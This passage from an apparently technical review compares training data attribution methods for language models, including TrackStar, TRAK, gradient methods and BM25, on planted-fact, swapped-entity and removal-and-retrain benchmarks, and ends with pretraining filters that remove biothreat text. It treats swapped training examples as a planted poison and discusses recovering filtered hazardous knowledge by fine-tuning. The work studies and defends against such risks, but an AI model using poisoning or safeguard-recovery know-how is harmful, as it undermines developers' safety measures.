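Chang and colleagues designed TrackStar to be efficient enough to score every document rather than a shortlist, and used it to trace 5,415 facts in an 8-billion-parameter model. They searched all 19.6 million T-REx sentences in one experiment and C4, the web corpus on which they had pretrained the model, in the other. The stored gradients for C4 alone took up 87 terabytes. They also ran Gecko, a text-embedding model that matches documents by meaning and, like BM25, has no access to the model under study.

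In the results table, recall at 10 counts a fact as traced if at least one supporting passage is among the top 10 retrieved, and the tail-patch figures are average increases in the probability of the correct answer.

| Method | T-REx: mean reciprocal rank | T-REx: recall at 10 | T-REx: tail-patch | C4: mean reciprocal rank | C4: recall at 10 | C4: tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | +0.41% | 0.687 | 0.845 | +0.83% |
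| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.794 | +0.31% | 0.636 | 0.826 | +0.54% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.02% | – | – | – |
| Gradient dot product | – | – | – | 0.003 | 0.015 | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.300 | 0.413 | +0.71% | 0.252 | 0.393 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90% | 0.338 | 0.515 | +2.11% |
| Sentences in the answer key | – | – | +0.52% | – | – | – |

Without the shortlist, TRAK failed almost completely. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 when Chang and colleagues gave it only about 300 distractors per query, as in the earlier benchmark, but 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million sentences. They attribute this largely to the kind of gradient TRAK uses and to its not scaling gradients to equal length. Most tests with planted text use pools of a few thousand documents, closer in size to the shortlist than to a pretraining corpus, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a method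 will work on pretraining data.

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that support a fact. In C4, it put a supporting passage in the top ten for 84.5 per cent of the facts, compared with 51.5 per cent for TrackStar. But TrackStar's passages had more influence on the model. A training step on one of them raised the probability of the answer about two and a half times as much as a step on one of BM25's. Even the T-REx sentences that explicitly state the fact had less effect than the passages TrackStar retrieved.

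Some of the passages TrackStar ranks highly could influence an answer without supporting it. When the model correctly completed "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa", TrackStar's top passage was a biography of an American professor called Alemayehu G. Mariam. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model guesses such rare facts from associations between names and nationalities. For facts that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in C4, close to 40 per cent of TrackStar's top ten passages state the fact and another 40 per cent at least partly match one of the names in it. Other passages are noise, such as the advertisement for a podcast about comics that ranked first for the founding of Cadillac in Detroit.

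The tail-patch has a built-in affinity with gradient methods. A step of plain gradient descent on passage $z$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If $\theta'$ stands for the new parameters, the loss on query $q$ changes by approximately

$$L(q,\theta')-L(q,\theta)\approx-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(q,\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta).$$

The right-hand side is the gradient dot product multiplied by $-\eta$. A gradient method therefore estimates nearly the same quantity that the tail-patch measures, while BM25 does not. The plain dot product should have benefited most from this similarity, but BM25 beat it on both influence and support. The dot product mainly retrieved long, irrelevant passages with large gradients, which raised the probability of the answer by only 0.04 per cent. The sentences in the T-REx experiment were not the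 documents the model had trained on, so the tail-patch there measures what the model could learn from a sentence now, not what it had learned from it.

Support and influence overlapped more as models improved. TrackStar's mean reciprocal rank on T-REx rose with the amount of pretraining and with model size, from 154 million to 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that more capable models rely more on passages that state the facts. It could also mean that TrackStar ranks documents more accurately when the model is better. Either way, support and influence still differed at 8 billion parameters, where the sentences in the answer key affected the model much less than the passages TrackStar selected.

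### Swapped entities

Jiao and colleagues attribute BM25's success on T-REx to the queries sharing too many words with the supporting sentences. They ran a reduced version of the benchmark with 285 facts, ten supporting examples for each and about 5,000 irrelevant ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, BM25 had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.850, compared with 0.465 for the best gradient method.

DATE-LM introduced a test with less overlap. It collected factual questions with 20 chosen entities as answers and replaced the answer with another entity in half of the training examples for each entity. In the paper's example, Canada replaces Italy, so a training example says that the cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada. The training set had 5,473 examples, including 3,000 irrelevant facts. A held-out question became a query if the model gave the swapped answer in all five attempts, as when it said that Pietro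 Ferrero died in Canada. The methods then had to find the swapped training examples.

This is closer to a planted poison than the T-REx task is. The training data doesn't need to include where Ferrero died, because the model can generalise from other answers in which Canada has replaced Italy. But the query's answer and the training examples responsible for it still share the word "Canada", which a keyword search can use if it includes the answer.

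Jiao and colleagues write that attribution "consistently outperforms" BM25 and representation similarity on this test. The table shows their results, but it omits DataInf and EK-FAC for the largest model because of the compute they require.

| Method | Recall at 50: Pythia-1b | Recall at 50: Llama-3.2-1B | Recall at 50: Llama-3.1-8B | Mean reciprocal rank: Pythia-1b | Mean reciprocal rank: Llama-3.2-1B | Mean reciprocal rank: Llama-3.1-8B |
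|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 | 0.771 | 0.683 | 0.826 |
| Representation similarity | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 | 0.790 | 0.758 | 0.965 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 | 0.768 | 0.786 | 0.303 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.970 |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 | 0.772 | 0.807 | 0.991 |
| DataInf | 0.472 | 0.475 | not run | 0.765 | 0.785 | not run |
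| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.485 | not run | 0.766 | 0.881 | not run |

On the two small models, every gradient method has much higher recall than BM25, which supports the claim as far as BM25 is concerned. The size of the training set implies about 60 swapped examples per entity on average, so on Pythia-1b, BM25 would put about 19 of them in its top 50 and LESS would put about 31.

The results differ on mean reciprocal rank. On Pythia-1b, BM25 scores 0.771, almost the same as LESS (0.772) and slightly above Grad-Dot, DataInf and EK-FAC. Representation similarity beats every gradient method there except Grad-Cos. On Llama-3.1-8B, Grad-Dot falls far below BM25 on both measures. "Consistently" is therefore too strong, since only Grad-Cos beats both baselines on every model and measure, and its lead over representation similarity on the largest model is 0.001 in recall and 0.005 in mean reciprocal rank.

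The smallest of these gaps don't show that either method is better. The held-out set must have contained about 275 questions, and Pythia-1b gave the swapped answer to 9.1 per cent of them, which leaves at most about 25 queries. If the first correct document for one of those queries slipped from first to second place, the mean reciprocal rank would fall by 0.02, which is more than BM25's lead of 0.006 over DataInf. The results suggest that on Pythia-1b, keyword search and four of the five gradient methods were equally good at putting one correct document near the top.

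### What a tie with keyword search implies

BM25 does not use the model. (Its scores in the table vary between models only because each model gave the swapped answer to different questions.) If it can score 0.771 on a test, a method can reach that score without any information about what the model learned, so a similar score for LESS is no evidence that LESS found the causes of the model's answers.

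In terms of probability, the weight of a score as evidence depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{the method tracks influence})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{the method only matches text})}.$$

When a text-matching method gets the same score, the denominator is large and the ratio cannot be much above 1, so the score is weak evidence about which kind of method produced it.

The argument is about the test and doesn't show that LESS works by matching words, since two methods can find the same documents in different ways. It also depends on the measure, because LESS and BM25 did differ in recall on the same queries. Recall matters more to a developer who wants to delete every source of a behaviour.

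Beating BM25 is also not enough to show that a method measures influence. On T-REx, Gecko found supporting sentences slightly better than BM25 did, and it doesn't use the model either. A score starts to count as evidence of influence only when it exceeds the best score a text-only method could achieve, and nobody knows what that is. On the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, BM25 alone already scores far above most gradient methods.

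### Deleting what each method finds

A defender of gradient methods can reply that BM25 does well because the T-REx key lists documents that support a statement, and BM25 is good at finding those. It might do badly if the test instead measured whether the model changes when those documents are removed from the training data.

The removal-and-retrain results mostly support this. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test on the T-REx benchmark. Deleting the examples that TRAK ranked highest and retraining reduced accuracy on the queries by 34 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for BM25's choices and only 12 per cent for the sentences in the answer key. On this benchmark, even a method that matched the key perfectly would have done much worse than TRAK at finding what the model relied on.

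Jiao and colleagues found something similar with their reduced T-REx benchmark and Llama-3.1-8B. LESS had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.010, so it hardly ever ranked a supporting example near the top. Yet after they deleted its ten highest-ranked examples and retrained, the model answered 29.3 per cent of the queries correctly, compared with 39.3 per cent after the same procedure with BM25. The examples LESS ranked highest may have influenced the answers without stating the facts. Or they may have taught the model how to fill in blanks at all, so that deleting them would hurt every answer. A control run with random deletions or a check on unrelated facts would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper reports neither.

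The contrast is even sharper in their swapped-entity test. On Llama-3.1-8B, Grad-Cos and representation similarity were practically tied against the key. Jiao and colleagues then deleted each method's top ten examples per entity and retrained the model. It still gave the swapped answer to 27.3 per cent of the queries after the BM25 deletions and 20.2 per cent after the representation similarity deletions, but only 1.0 per cent after the Grad-Cos deletions. The 1.0 per cent is surprisingly low, since about 50 swapped examples per entity should have remained in the training set, and the test needs to be repeated with several training runs. Grad-Cos and LESS did better than BM25 on all three models, while Grad-Dot did worse than BM25 on two of them.

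Keyword search can also beat gradient methods at finding influential passages. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2-style model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia summaries and had it write sentences about given subjects. They then took one training step on the passages that each method ranked highest and measured the percentage change, up or down, in the probability of the generated sentence. BM25's top passage changed it by 159 per cent, TrackStar's by 3.9 per cent and a random one by 1.6 per cent. With the top ten passages, the figures were 57.0, 8.9 and 8.8 per cent, so TrackStar did no better than chance.

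Several differences from Chang and colleagues' experiment could explain this. Berdoz and colleagues used a far smaller model and left out the part of TrackStar that adapts it to a particular set of queries. They also traced whole sentences in the model's own words, which probably resembled its training text more closely than one-word answers in a template. Their own method, which ranks training passages by how much their loss changes when training makes the generated sentence more or less likely, beat BM25 in every comparison except the one using a single passage.

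The evidence from retraining and tail-patches therefore shows that some gradient methods pick up information about the model that keyword search lacks, at least for facts. Scores against an answer key are still a poor measure of influence, because Grad-Cos and representation similarity had the same score but very different effects, which only retraining revealed. To measure influence with a planted test, the experimenter has to delete what each method found, including what BM25 found, and train again.

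In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) check their answer key by retraining. They train one small model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences that contain a given fact. They require that the first model prefer the correct answer to every alternative and that the second does not. This shows that the removed sentences, as a group, taught the model the fact. They also score each training sentence by its influence on the correct answer minus its influence on a wrong one, which cancels out the influence of sentences that merely resemble the question. Across three gradient methods, they found that the top-ranked sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact the model had learned.

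## What happens when planted text is repeated, reworded or surrounded by look-alikes

BM25 beat the gradient methods on Wikipedia sentences but lost to some of them on invented and swapped facts. Those benchmarks differ in training text, queries and tasks, so it is hard to tell why. Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) to change one property of the planted text at a time. They varied how many documents teach each fact, how many facts there are, and whether the training set also contains look-alikes (lexical distractors). Ordinary text contains a lot of repetition and many look-alikes, so a method that gets worse as these increase is a poor candidate for tracing natural capabilities.

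### Invented functions and routing rules

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on two kinds of fictitious knowledge. In the function task, each fact is an invented function that returns the same invented value for every input, so f7 always returns v7. The names are new tokens added to the model's vocabulary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents in seven genres, including tutorials, cheat sheets and annotated test files. The queries read "The output of f7(67) is". The documents contain neither that wording nor any example with an input between 1 and 100, so the model has to apply the fact rather than recite a sentence.

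In the routing task, each fact is a rule for sorting one category of everyday objects into two queues, Cedar and Birch. Only one of an object's four properties matters. For example, a suitcase with a red strap goes to Birch whether or not it is torn, heavy or locked. Each document lists eight sorted cases and then states the rule. The query uses a noun that never appears in the documents, such as "valise", and a new combination of properties.

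The main experiments used 50 facts, with 1 to 50 documents per fact, all worded differently. In another version of the function task, Yu and colleagues added one distractor for every document: a single line, such as "The output of g7(42) is v7", that copies the query's wording and ends in the right answer but describes a different function. They scored each method by the share of a fact's N documents that it ranked in its top N.

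| Method | Functions, 1 document per fact | Functions, 10 | Functions, 50 | With distractors, 1 | With distractors, 50 | Rules, 3 | Rules, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, gradients compressed to 4,000 numbers | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| TRAK, compressed to 126,976 numbers | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
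| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| TracIn | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Representation similarity | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A random ranking scores 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors. BM25 does well throughout because the name "f7" occurs only in documents about f7 and each routing rule has its own property words. Yu and colleagues consider this a limitation of their benchmark and call for datasets in which shared words are not a reliable shortcut.

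Repetition made attribution worse for TRAK and EK-FAC, the two methods that worked well with one document per fact. Yu and colleagues conclude that it does so consistently, but Grad-Dot and TracIn, which never found many documents, found slightly more with 50 per fact than with one. Much of TRAK's steep drop comes from its standard setting, which compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers. When Yu and colleagues kept about 30 times as many, TRAK still found half of the documents at 50 per fact.

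Every run without distractors lasted about 1,000 training steps, so the model trained on each document 200 times when there was one per fact but only four times when there were 50. A drop in recall could therefore reflect the number of documents per fact, the number of passes over each document, or both.

The number of facts mattered less for most methods, but EK-FAC was an exception. With ten documents per fact, its recall on the function task fell from 0.67 for 50 facts to 0.22 for 100, a bigger drop than fifty-fold repetition caused. A pretraining corpus contains far more than 100 facts.

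Distractors lowered scores the most, reducing even the wider version of TRAK from 0.97 to 0.01 with one document per fact. The answer key counts every distractor ranked above a document about f7 as a mistake. But the distractors are the only training text with the query's wording, and the model learns from each one that v7 can follow that wording, so some of them may influence the answer. Yu and colleagues didn't retrain without the distractors to check, so the test shows that the methods fail to find supporting documents, but not how badly they misjudge influence.

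### Why the scores go wrong

A gradient method normally gives each document one score. Because a document's loss is the average of the losses on its tokens, the score is also an average. If document $d$ has $T$ tokens and $\tau_t(d,q)$ is the score of token $t$ for query $q$, then

$$\tau(d,q)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tau_t(d,q).$$

Yu and colleagues looked at the token scores separately. A function document has about 240 tokens, of which only a few describe what the function returns. The rest are headings, code syntax and filler, and their scores have little to do with the query. Averaging all the scores obscures the few that matter, an effect Yu and colleagues call dilution.

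The usual training loss makes this worse. Cross-entropy, the loss on which language models train, is $-\ln p$ for a token to which the model gives probability $p$. Its gradient is small when the model already predicts the token confidently. To see how small, compare it with the negative log-odds, $-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Differentiating both gives

$$\nabla_\theta(-\ln p)=-\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p},\qquad \nabla_\theta\!\left(-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)=-\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p\,(1-p)}.$$

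The cross-entropy gradient points in the same direction as the log-odds gradient but is $(1-p)$ times as long. It is half as long for a token with $p=0.5$ and one hundredth as long for a token with $p=0.99$. Other things being equal, the second token therefore counts one fiftieth as much as the first. A model trained many times on "f7 returns v7" gives v7 a probability near 1, so the token that states the fact adds almost nothing to the document's score.

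This is closely related to the saturation that Akyürek and colleagues blamed for TracIn's failures, but it acts on the documents rather than the query. When the query has a one-token answer, the query's factor multiplies every document's score by the same amount, so it can't change their order at a given checkpoint. The factors inside the documents can change the order because they differ from token to token.

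An example shows how the two problems combine. Suppose document A has 100 tokens. One token contains the fact and has a log-odds score of 10 and a probability of 0.99, and the other 99 score zero. Document B is irrelevant, but each of its 100 tokens has a log-odds score of 0.02 and a probability of 0.5.

| Scoring rule | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, all tokens | 0.001 | 0.01 |
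| Cross-entropy, ten highest tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Log-odds, all tokens | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Log-odds, ten highest tokens | 1 | 0.02 |

Under the standard rule, the irrelevant document scores ten times as high as A. Averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens makes the two scores equal, while switching to log-odds instead makes A's score higher. Doing both makes A's score 50 times as high as the irrelevant document's.

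Yu and colleagues propose these two repairs, and their results show a similar pattern. On one model trained with distractors and 50 documents per fact, Grad-Dot's recall was 0.01 under the standard rule, 0.30 with only the ten highest tokens, 0.35 with log-odds alone and 1.00 with both.

### What the repairs recover

Yu and colleagues applied both repairs to the six methods that allow separate token scores and normally use cross-entropy. Averaged over all versions of the benchmark, the gain in recall ranged from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for Grad-Dot. The table shows recall before and after the repairs, averaged over the different numbers of documents per fact. It uses the version of TracIn with compressed gradients because the exact version has no token scores.

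| Method | Functions | With distractors | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| TracIn, compressed | 0.14 → 1.00 | 0.04 → 0.99 | 0.06 → 0.32 |
| LoGra | 0.08 → 0.92 | 0.00 → 0.74 | 0.06 → 0.18 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| BM25 (no repair) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Akyürek and colleagues had worried that when many documents teach the same thing, each one's signal would become too weak to detect. The near-perfect scores on functions show that, at least on this task, the gradients still contained the necessary information even with 50 documents per fact.

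Distractors outranked the real documents largely because they were short, rather than because they resembled the query. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a function document about 240, so averaging token scores divides the document's total by a number 20 times larger. When Yu and colleagues summed the log-odds token scores instead, without selecting any tokens, Grad-Dot rose from 0.05 to 0.85 and EK-FAC from 0.18 to 0.99. Length can also bias scores in the other direction. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) notes that LESS compares gradients by cosine to stop long answers from dominating. Cosine did not solve the distractor problem, though, since Grad-Cos averaged 0.04 with distractors.

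TRAK already uses log-odds, but it then multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens, which brings the confidence factor back. The model had memorised the function documents, so their multipliers were only 0.007 to 0.009, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors. With distractors present, removing the multiplier raised TRAK's recall from 0.01 to 0.85 when there was one document per fact, but recall stayed at zero with 50 documents per fact. Without distractors, recall with 50 documents per fact stayed at 0.07. The confidence factor therefore doesn't explain why TRAK fails under repetition, and the compression is a more likely cause.

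The routing rules remain difficult even for EK-FAC, which does best after the repairs. Its recall fell from 0.87 with five documents per rule to 0.41 with 50. The log-odds repair works by emphasizing the tokens that match the answer. On the function task, such a token almost identifies the fact, because each function has its own value. But every routing document contains both "Cedar" and "Birch", so the answer alone can't show which rule a document teaches. Much practical knowledge presents the same problem, because words such as "yes", "higher" or "two hours" can each answer thousands of unrelated questions.

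Results also depend on how many tokens a method keeps. Yu and colleagues found that the best number was larger for routing rules than for functions, and they acknowledge that real cases have no known correct answers to help choose the number.

The confidence factor may be less important in pretraining than in this benchmark. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their models only on planted text, with at least four passes over every document. This lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, from 49.5 per cent to between 20 and 34 per cent in the three models they tested. A model trained on a passage once among billions of others will seldom assign 99 per cent probability to the passage's key token, unless many other passages have taught it the same thing.

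### From invented functions to real facts

Yu and colleagues then tested the repairs on real text by deleting examples and retraining the model. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, on the T-REx benchmark and chose 50 factual questions that it had learned to answer during fine-tuning. The answer key lists 11,522 examples that state the relevant facts. For each method, they deleted the same number of examples, selected by that method, and retrained the model with eight random seeds. Control models retrained with nothing deleted answered 86 per cent of the 50 questions correctly on average. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell below the control's after each deletion. Its last two columns describe the repaired version of each gradient method.

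| What was deleted | Drop, standard version | Drop, repaired version | Share of the key's examples deleted | Drop on other facts of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC's choices | 30 | 46 | 28% | 13.9 |
| TRAK's choices | 8 | 40 | 24% | 11.7 |
| Grad-Dot's choices | 7 | 23 | 18% | 7.7 |
| BM25's choices | 15 | – | 76% | 2.4 |
| All examples in the key | 9 | – | 100% | 1.1 |

TRAK and Grad-Dot did worse than BM25 without the repairs, but all three gradient methods had a larger effect than BM25 once repaired. BM25's figure comes from only three retraining runs, however, so its gap to Grad-Dot could be noise. TRAK's improvement is partly due to a weak starting point, because Yu and colleagues used a single model, whereas the original TRAK experiment used ten and found a drop of 34 per cent without any repair.

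Almost all of the improvement came from the log-odds. (TRAK has no token scores, so its repair was just to remove the multiplier.) Selecting the ten highest tokens, which had been vital on the invented functions with distractors, changed the drop by at most six points in either direction. So of two repairs that Yu and colleagues developed on planted text, only the log-odds helped much on natural facts.

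The methods ranked only partly the same on the two tests. EK-FAC was the best gradient method on both. But on the invented functions, repaired Grad-Dot had almost perfect recall, while TRAK without its multiplier averaged 0.37. On T-REx, TRAK's deletions did nearly twice as much damage as Grad-Dot's, so anyone who had used the planted test to choose between the two would have picked the worse one for T-REx.

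As in the original TRAK experiment, deleting every example in the key had little effect. Some of the remaining sentences may still state the facts. It is also likely that mT5-small had already learned many of these facts in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly taught it how to produce the answer.

The earlier retraining experiments left open whether gradient methods find the sources of a fact or just examples that teach the model how to answer. The final column suggests they find some of each. Deleting the examples EK-FAC chose also lowered scores by 13.9 points on other facts of the same kind, such as other people's employers if the query was about an employer. Yu and colleagues infer that some of the top-ranked examples teach the general pattern of answers. But scores on the 50 chosen facts fell about three times as much, and scores on facts of other kinds hardly changed.

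BM25's choices covered far more of the key than the repaired EK-FAC's did, but had only a third as much effect. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* reports a similar split. Methods of the same type are partly interchangeable, but methods based on gradients, on internal activations and on word overlap only partly agree on which data mattered.

### Rewording and look-alikes

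The documents in CATT differ in wording from one another and from the queries, but Yu and colleagues didn't vary how much they differ. *FASTTRACK* shows that paraphrased queries hurt BM25 and argues that rewording can also hurt gradient methods. If two training examples contain the same text but turn it into different question-and-answer pairs, their gradients may be unrelated, because the loss depends on which words the model has to predict.

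*Select or Project?* (2026) tests this without invented facts. It paraphrases a training example, uses the paraphrase as the query and checks whether a method can pick out the original from the examples that BM25 ranks as most similar. A paraphrase should change a model in much the same way as its original, so a method that can't match the two can't be trusted to rank influence, but passing the test doesn't show that a method can be trusted.

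Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, went furthest in separating documents that support an answer from documents that only look as if they do. They used three language models to write FakeWiki, a collection of 3,537 encyclopaedia articles about people, places and concepts that don't exist. Each article came with five short questions and three kinds of rewritten version. Paraphrases keep the facts and change the wording. "Retro-generated" documents hide the answers in an article on an unrelated subject, such as a fact about biology in a footnote about architecture. "Anti-documents" keep the topic, the name and most of the wording but change or delete the information needed to answer the questions.

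They continued pretraining nine models on all this text, then asked them the questions plainly and in four altered forms: with content words replaced by unrelated ones, framed as a role-play, surrounded by irrelevant text, or asked indirectly. Each method was given the model's response, usually with the question, and scored a hit if its top ten included any version of the article that still contained the facts. The table gives the percentage of hits for the two largest models in three of the five conditions.

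| Method | Qwen3-8B: plain | Qwen3-8B: words replaced | Qwen3-8B: indirect | Llama-3.1-8B: plain | Llama-3.1-8B: words replaced | Llama-3.1-8B: indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash, question and answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| SBERT, question and answer | 39.7 | 12.4 | 9.1 | 28.9 | 9.5 | 4.0 |
| BGE, question and answer | 43.1 | 16.6 | 11.3 | 33.3 | 13.4 | 5.9 |
| BGE, answer only | 30.8 | 43.0 | 11.4 | 4.3 | 37.3 | 3.8 |
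| SteerFuse | 76.4 | 30.1 | 20.1 | 57.8 | 37.7 | 9.6 |
| ScoringModel | 78.1 | 53.9 | 21.6 | 76.7 | 59.5 | 18.2 |

SBERT and BGE, like Gecko, are text-embedding models. The last two rows are the paper's own methods. SteerFuse averages the studied model's activations over a document, compares the result with the vectors the model uses to output the words of the answer, and combines this with SBERT's score. ScoringModel is a small network trained on known pairs of responses and source articles, with anti-documents among the wrong answers.

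The phrasing of a question affects how often its source is found. Replacing the question's words cut SBERT's hits by more than two thirds on both models, and every method did poorly on indirect questions. Averaged over the nine models, ScoringModel found a source for 77.2 per cent of the plain questions and 17.7 per cent of the indirect ones.

The eleven baselines in this experiment include neither BM25 nor any gradient method, so keyword search isn't tested fairly. MinHash measures shared wording, but it compares two whole texts, so a response of a few words overlaps very little with a 500-word article, whether or not the article is the source. BM25 might do much better, at least on plain questions that contain an invented name.

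The top-ten measure is also lenient towards methods that recognise only the topic, because a method scores a hit even if it returns both an article and its anti-document in the top ten. Checking only the first result is stricter. On plain questions with Qwen3-8B, SBERT's first result was correct 11.2 per cent of the time and ScoringModel's 59.5 per cent.

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier suggest that larger models carry more recoverable information about their sources, because ScoringModel's lead over the baselines was greatest on the larger models. But the lead grew mainly because the baselines did worse. On the altered questions, ScoringModel averaged 49.2 per cent for Llama-3.2-1B and 51.1 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, while the best baseline fell from 44.4 to 24.2 per cent. The baselines see only text, so something about the larger model's responses must have made them harder to match.

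SteerFuse attributes about 96 per cent of the gain from combining the two scores to SBERT. That is hard to reconcile with its hit rate of 76.4 per cent on Qwen3-8B, because what appears to be the same SBERT model reaches only 39.7 per cent alone. ScoringModel gives clearer evidence that a model's internal states help. When the question's words were replaced, a version using only the model's internal states found more than three times as many sources as a version using only text, though the text version did better on plain and indirect questions.

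ScoringModel is hard to apply to a natural capability because it is trained on thousands of responses whose sources are already known. It also finds documents that support a response, and no one retrained a model to test whether those documents had mattered. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier warn against treating a high rank as proof that a document caused an output.

### Knowledge in pieces

In both benchmarks, a single document always contains the whole fact, so the model never has to combine parts of it from several documents. Every function document gives the function's return value, every routing document states the whole rule, and the answer to each FakeWiki question appears in a single article and its rewritten versions. Raising the number of documents from 1 to 50 supplies the same fact 50 times.

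People who can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure have usually learned how from several sources, such as a textbook, a supplier's manual and a forum post about a failed attempt. No single document contains the whole skill, and some may be useful only in combination with others. Yu and colleagues mention support scattered across several concepts as a direction for future work, but neither they nor Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier tested it. Researchers could plant such a case, for example by putting one step of an invented procedure in each document and asking about the whole procedure. The answer key would then list documents that each support only part of the answer, and a repair that relies on finding the few tokens that match the answer might miss all of these documents.

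## Where hazardous knowledge comes from and what attribution can find of it

Natural hazardous capabilities are hard to trace if the knowledge behind them is repeated and scattered across ordinary training text. Developers can check whether it is by deleting the text on a subject, training a new model on the rest and testing what the model still knows. Researchers have run such experiments to try to make models safer. These experiments amount to removal-and-retrain tests on pretraining data, except that the text to delete is selected by a topic filter rather than an attribution method.

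### Deleting a subject before pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 410 million web documents, or 500 billion tokens. A final phase, called annealing, added 50 billion tokens, half from web pages and most of the rest from academic papers, Wikipedia and instructions with answers. They trained one model on all of this data and others on versions without text related to biological threats.

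The filter uses a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers in the WMDP forget set, a collection of 24,453 biology papers assembled for experiments on removing this kind of knowledge. It flags any document that contains at least two of the terms. The strict version deletes every flagged document, which removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of the annealing documents. The milder version passes flagged documents to a small classifier and deletes only those it labels as relevant, which reduced the annealing deletions to 4.96 per cent.

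O'Brien and colleagues scored the models on WMDP's biology questions in two ways. For the multiple-choice score, they left out 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. For the cloze score, they did not show the model the options together, and they took the option to which it assigned the highest probability as its answer. Guessing gives 25 per cent on either score. MMLU, in the last column, is a broad test of knowledge.

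| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP multiple choice | WMDP cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Strict | Mild | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Mild | Mild | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Mild | Strict | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

Every filtered model fell to about chance on the cloze questions. On multiple choice, filtering removed between a third and a half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. The remaining lead could come from relevant text that the filter missed, general biology that helps a model rule out options, or test-taking tricks. The cloze scores make missed text less likely, but the unfiltered model's lead on those questions was so small that any remaining lead would be hard to detect. There was no control model trained with a random 8 per cent of the documents removed, but MMLU fell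 by less than two points, so the loss was specific to the subject.

A low score can also come from a model that still has the knowledge but no longer shows it. O'Brien and colleagues tested for this with further training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text soon restored the knowledge in models that had learned it from unfiltered data and then been treated to suppress it, but didn't change the filtered models' scores. Training on multiple-choice questions from other subjects raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by about two points each, so lack of practice with the format didn't explain the filtered models' low scores.

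They then fine-tuned the models on the forget set, in two passes totalling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards. But they could still answer questions when given a passage containing the answer, and no model withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. The filtered models had apparently never learned much of the material, so the deleted documents as a group were its main source.

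### Specialist papers or ordinary pages

Some of this evidence suggests that hazardous knowledge comes from a small part of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge "arises only from a small subset of training documents", unlike a tendency such as toxicity, which a model can show without any specific knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes some types of training data as disproportionately responsible for dangerous capabilities. It also reports that filtering appears to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

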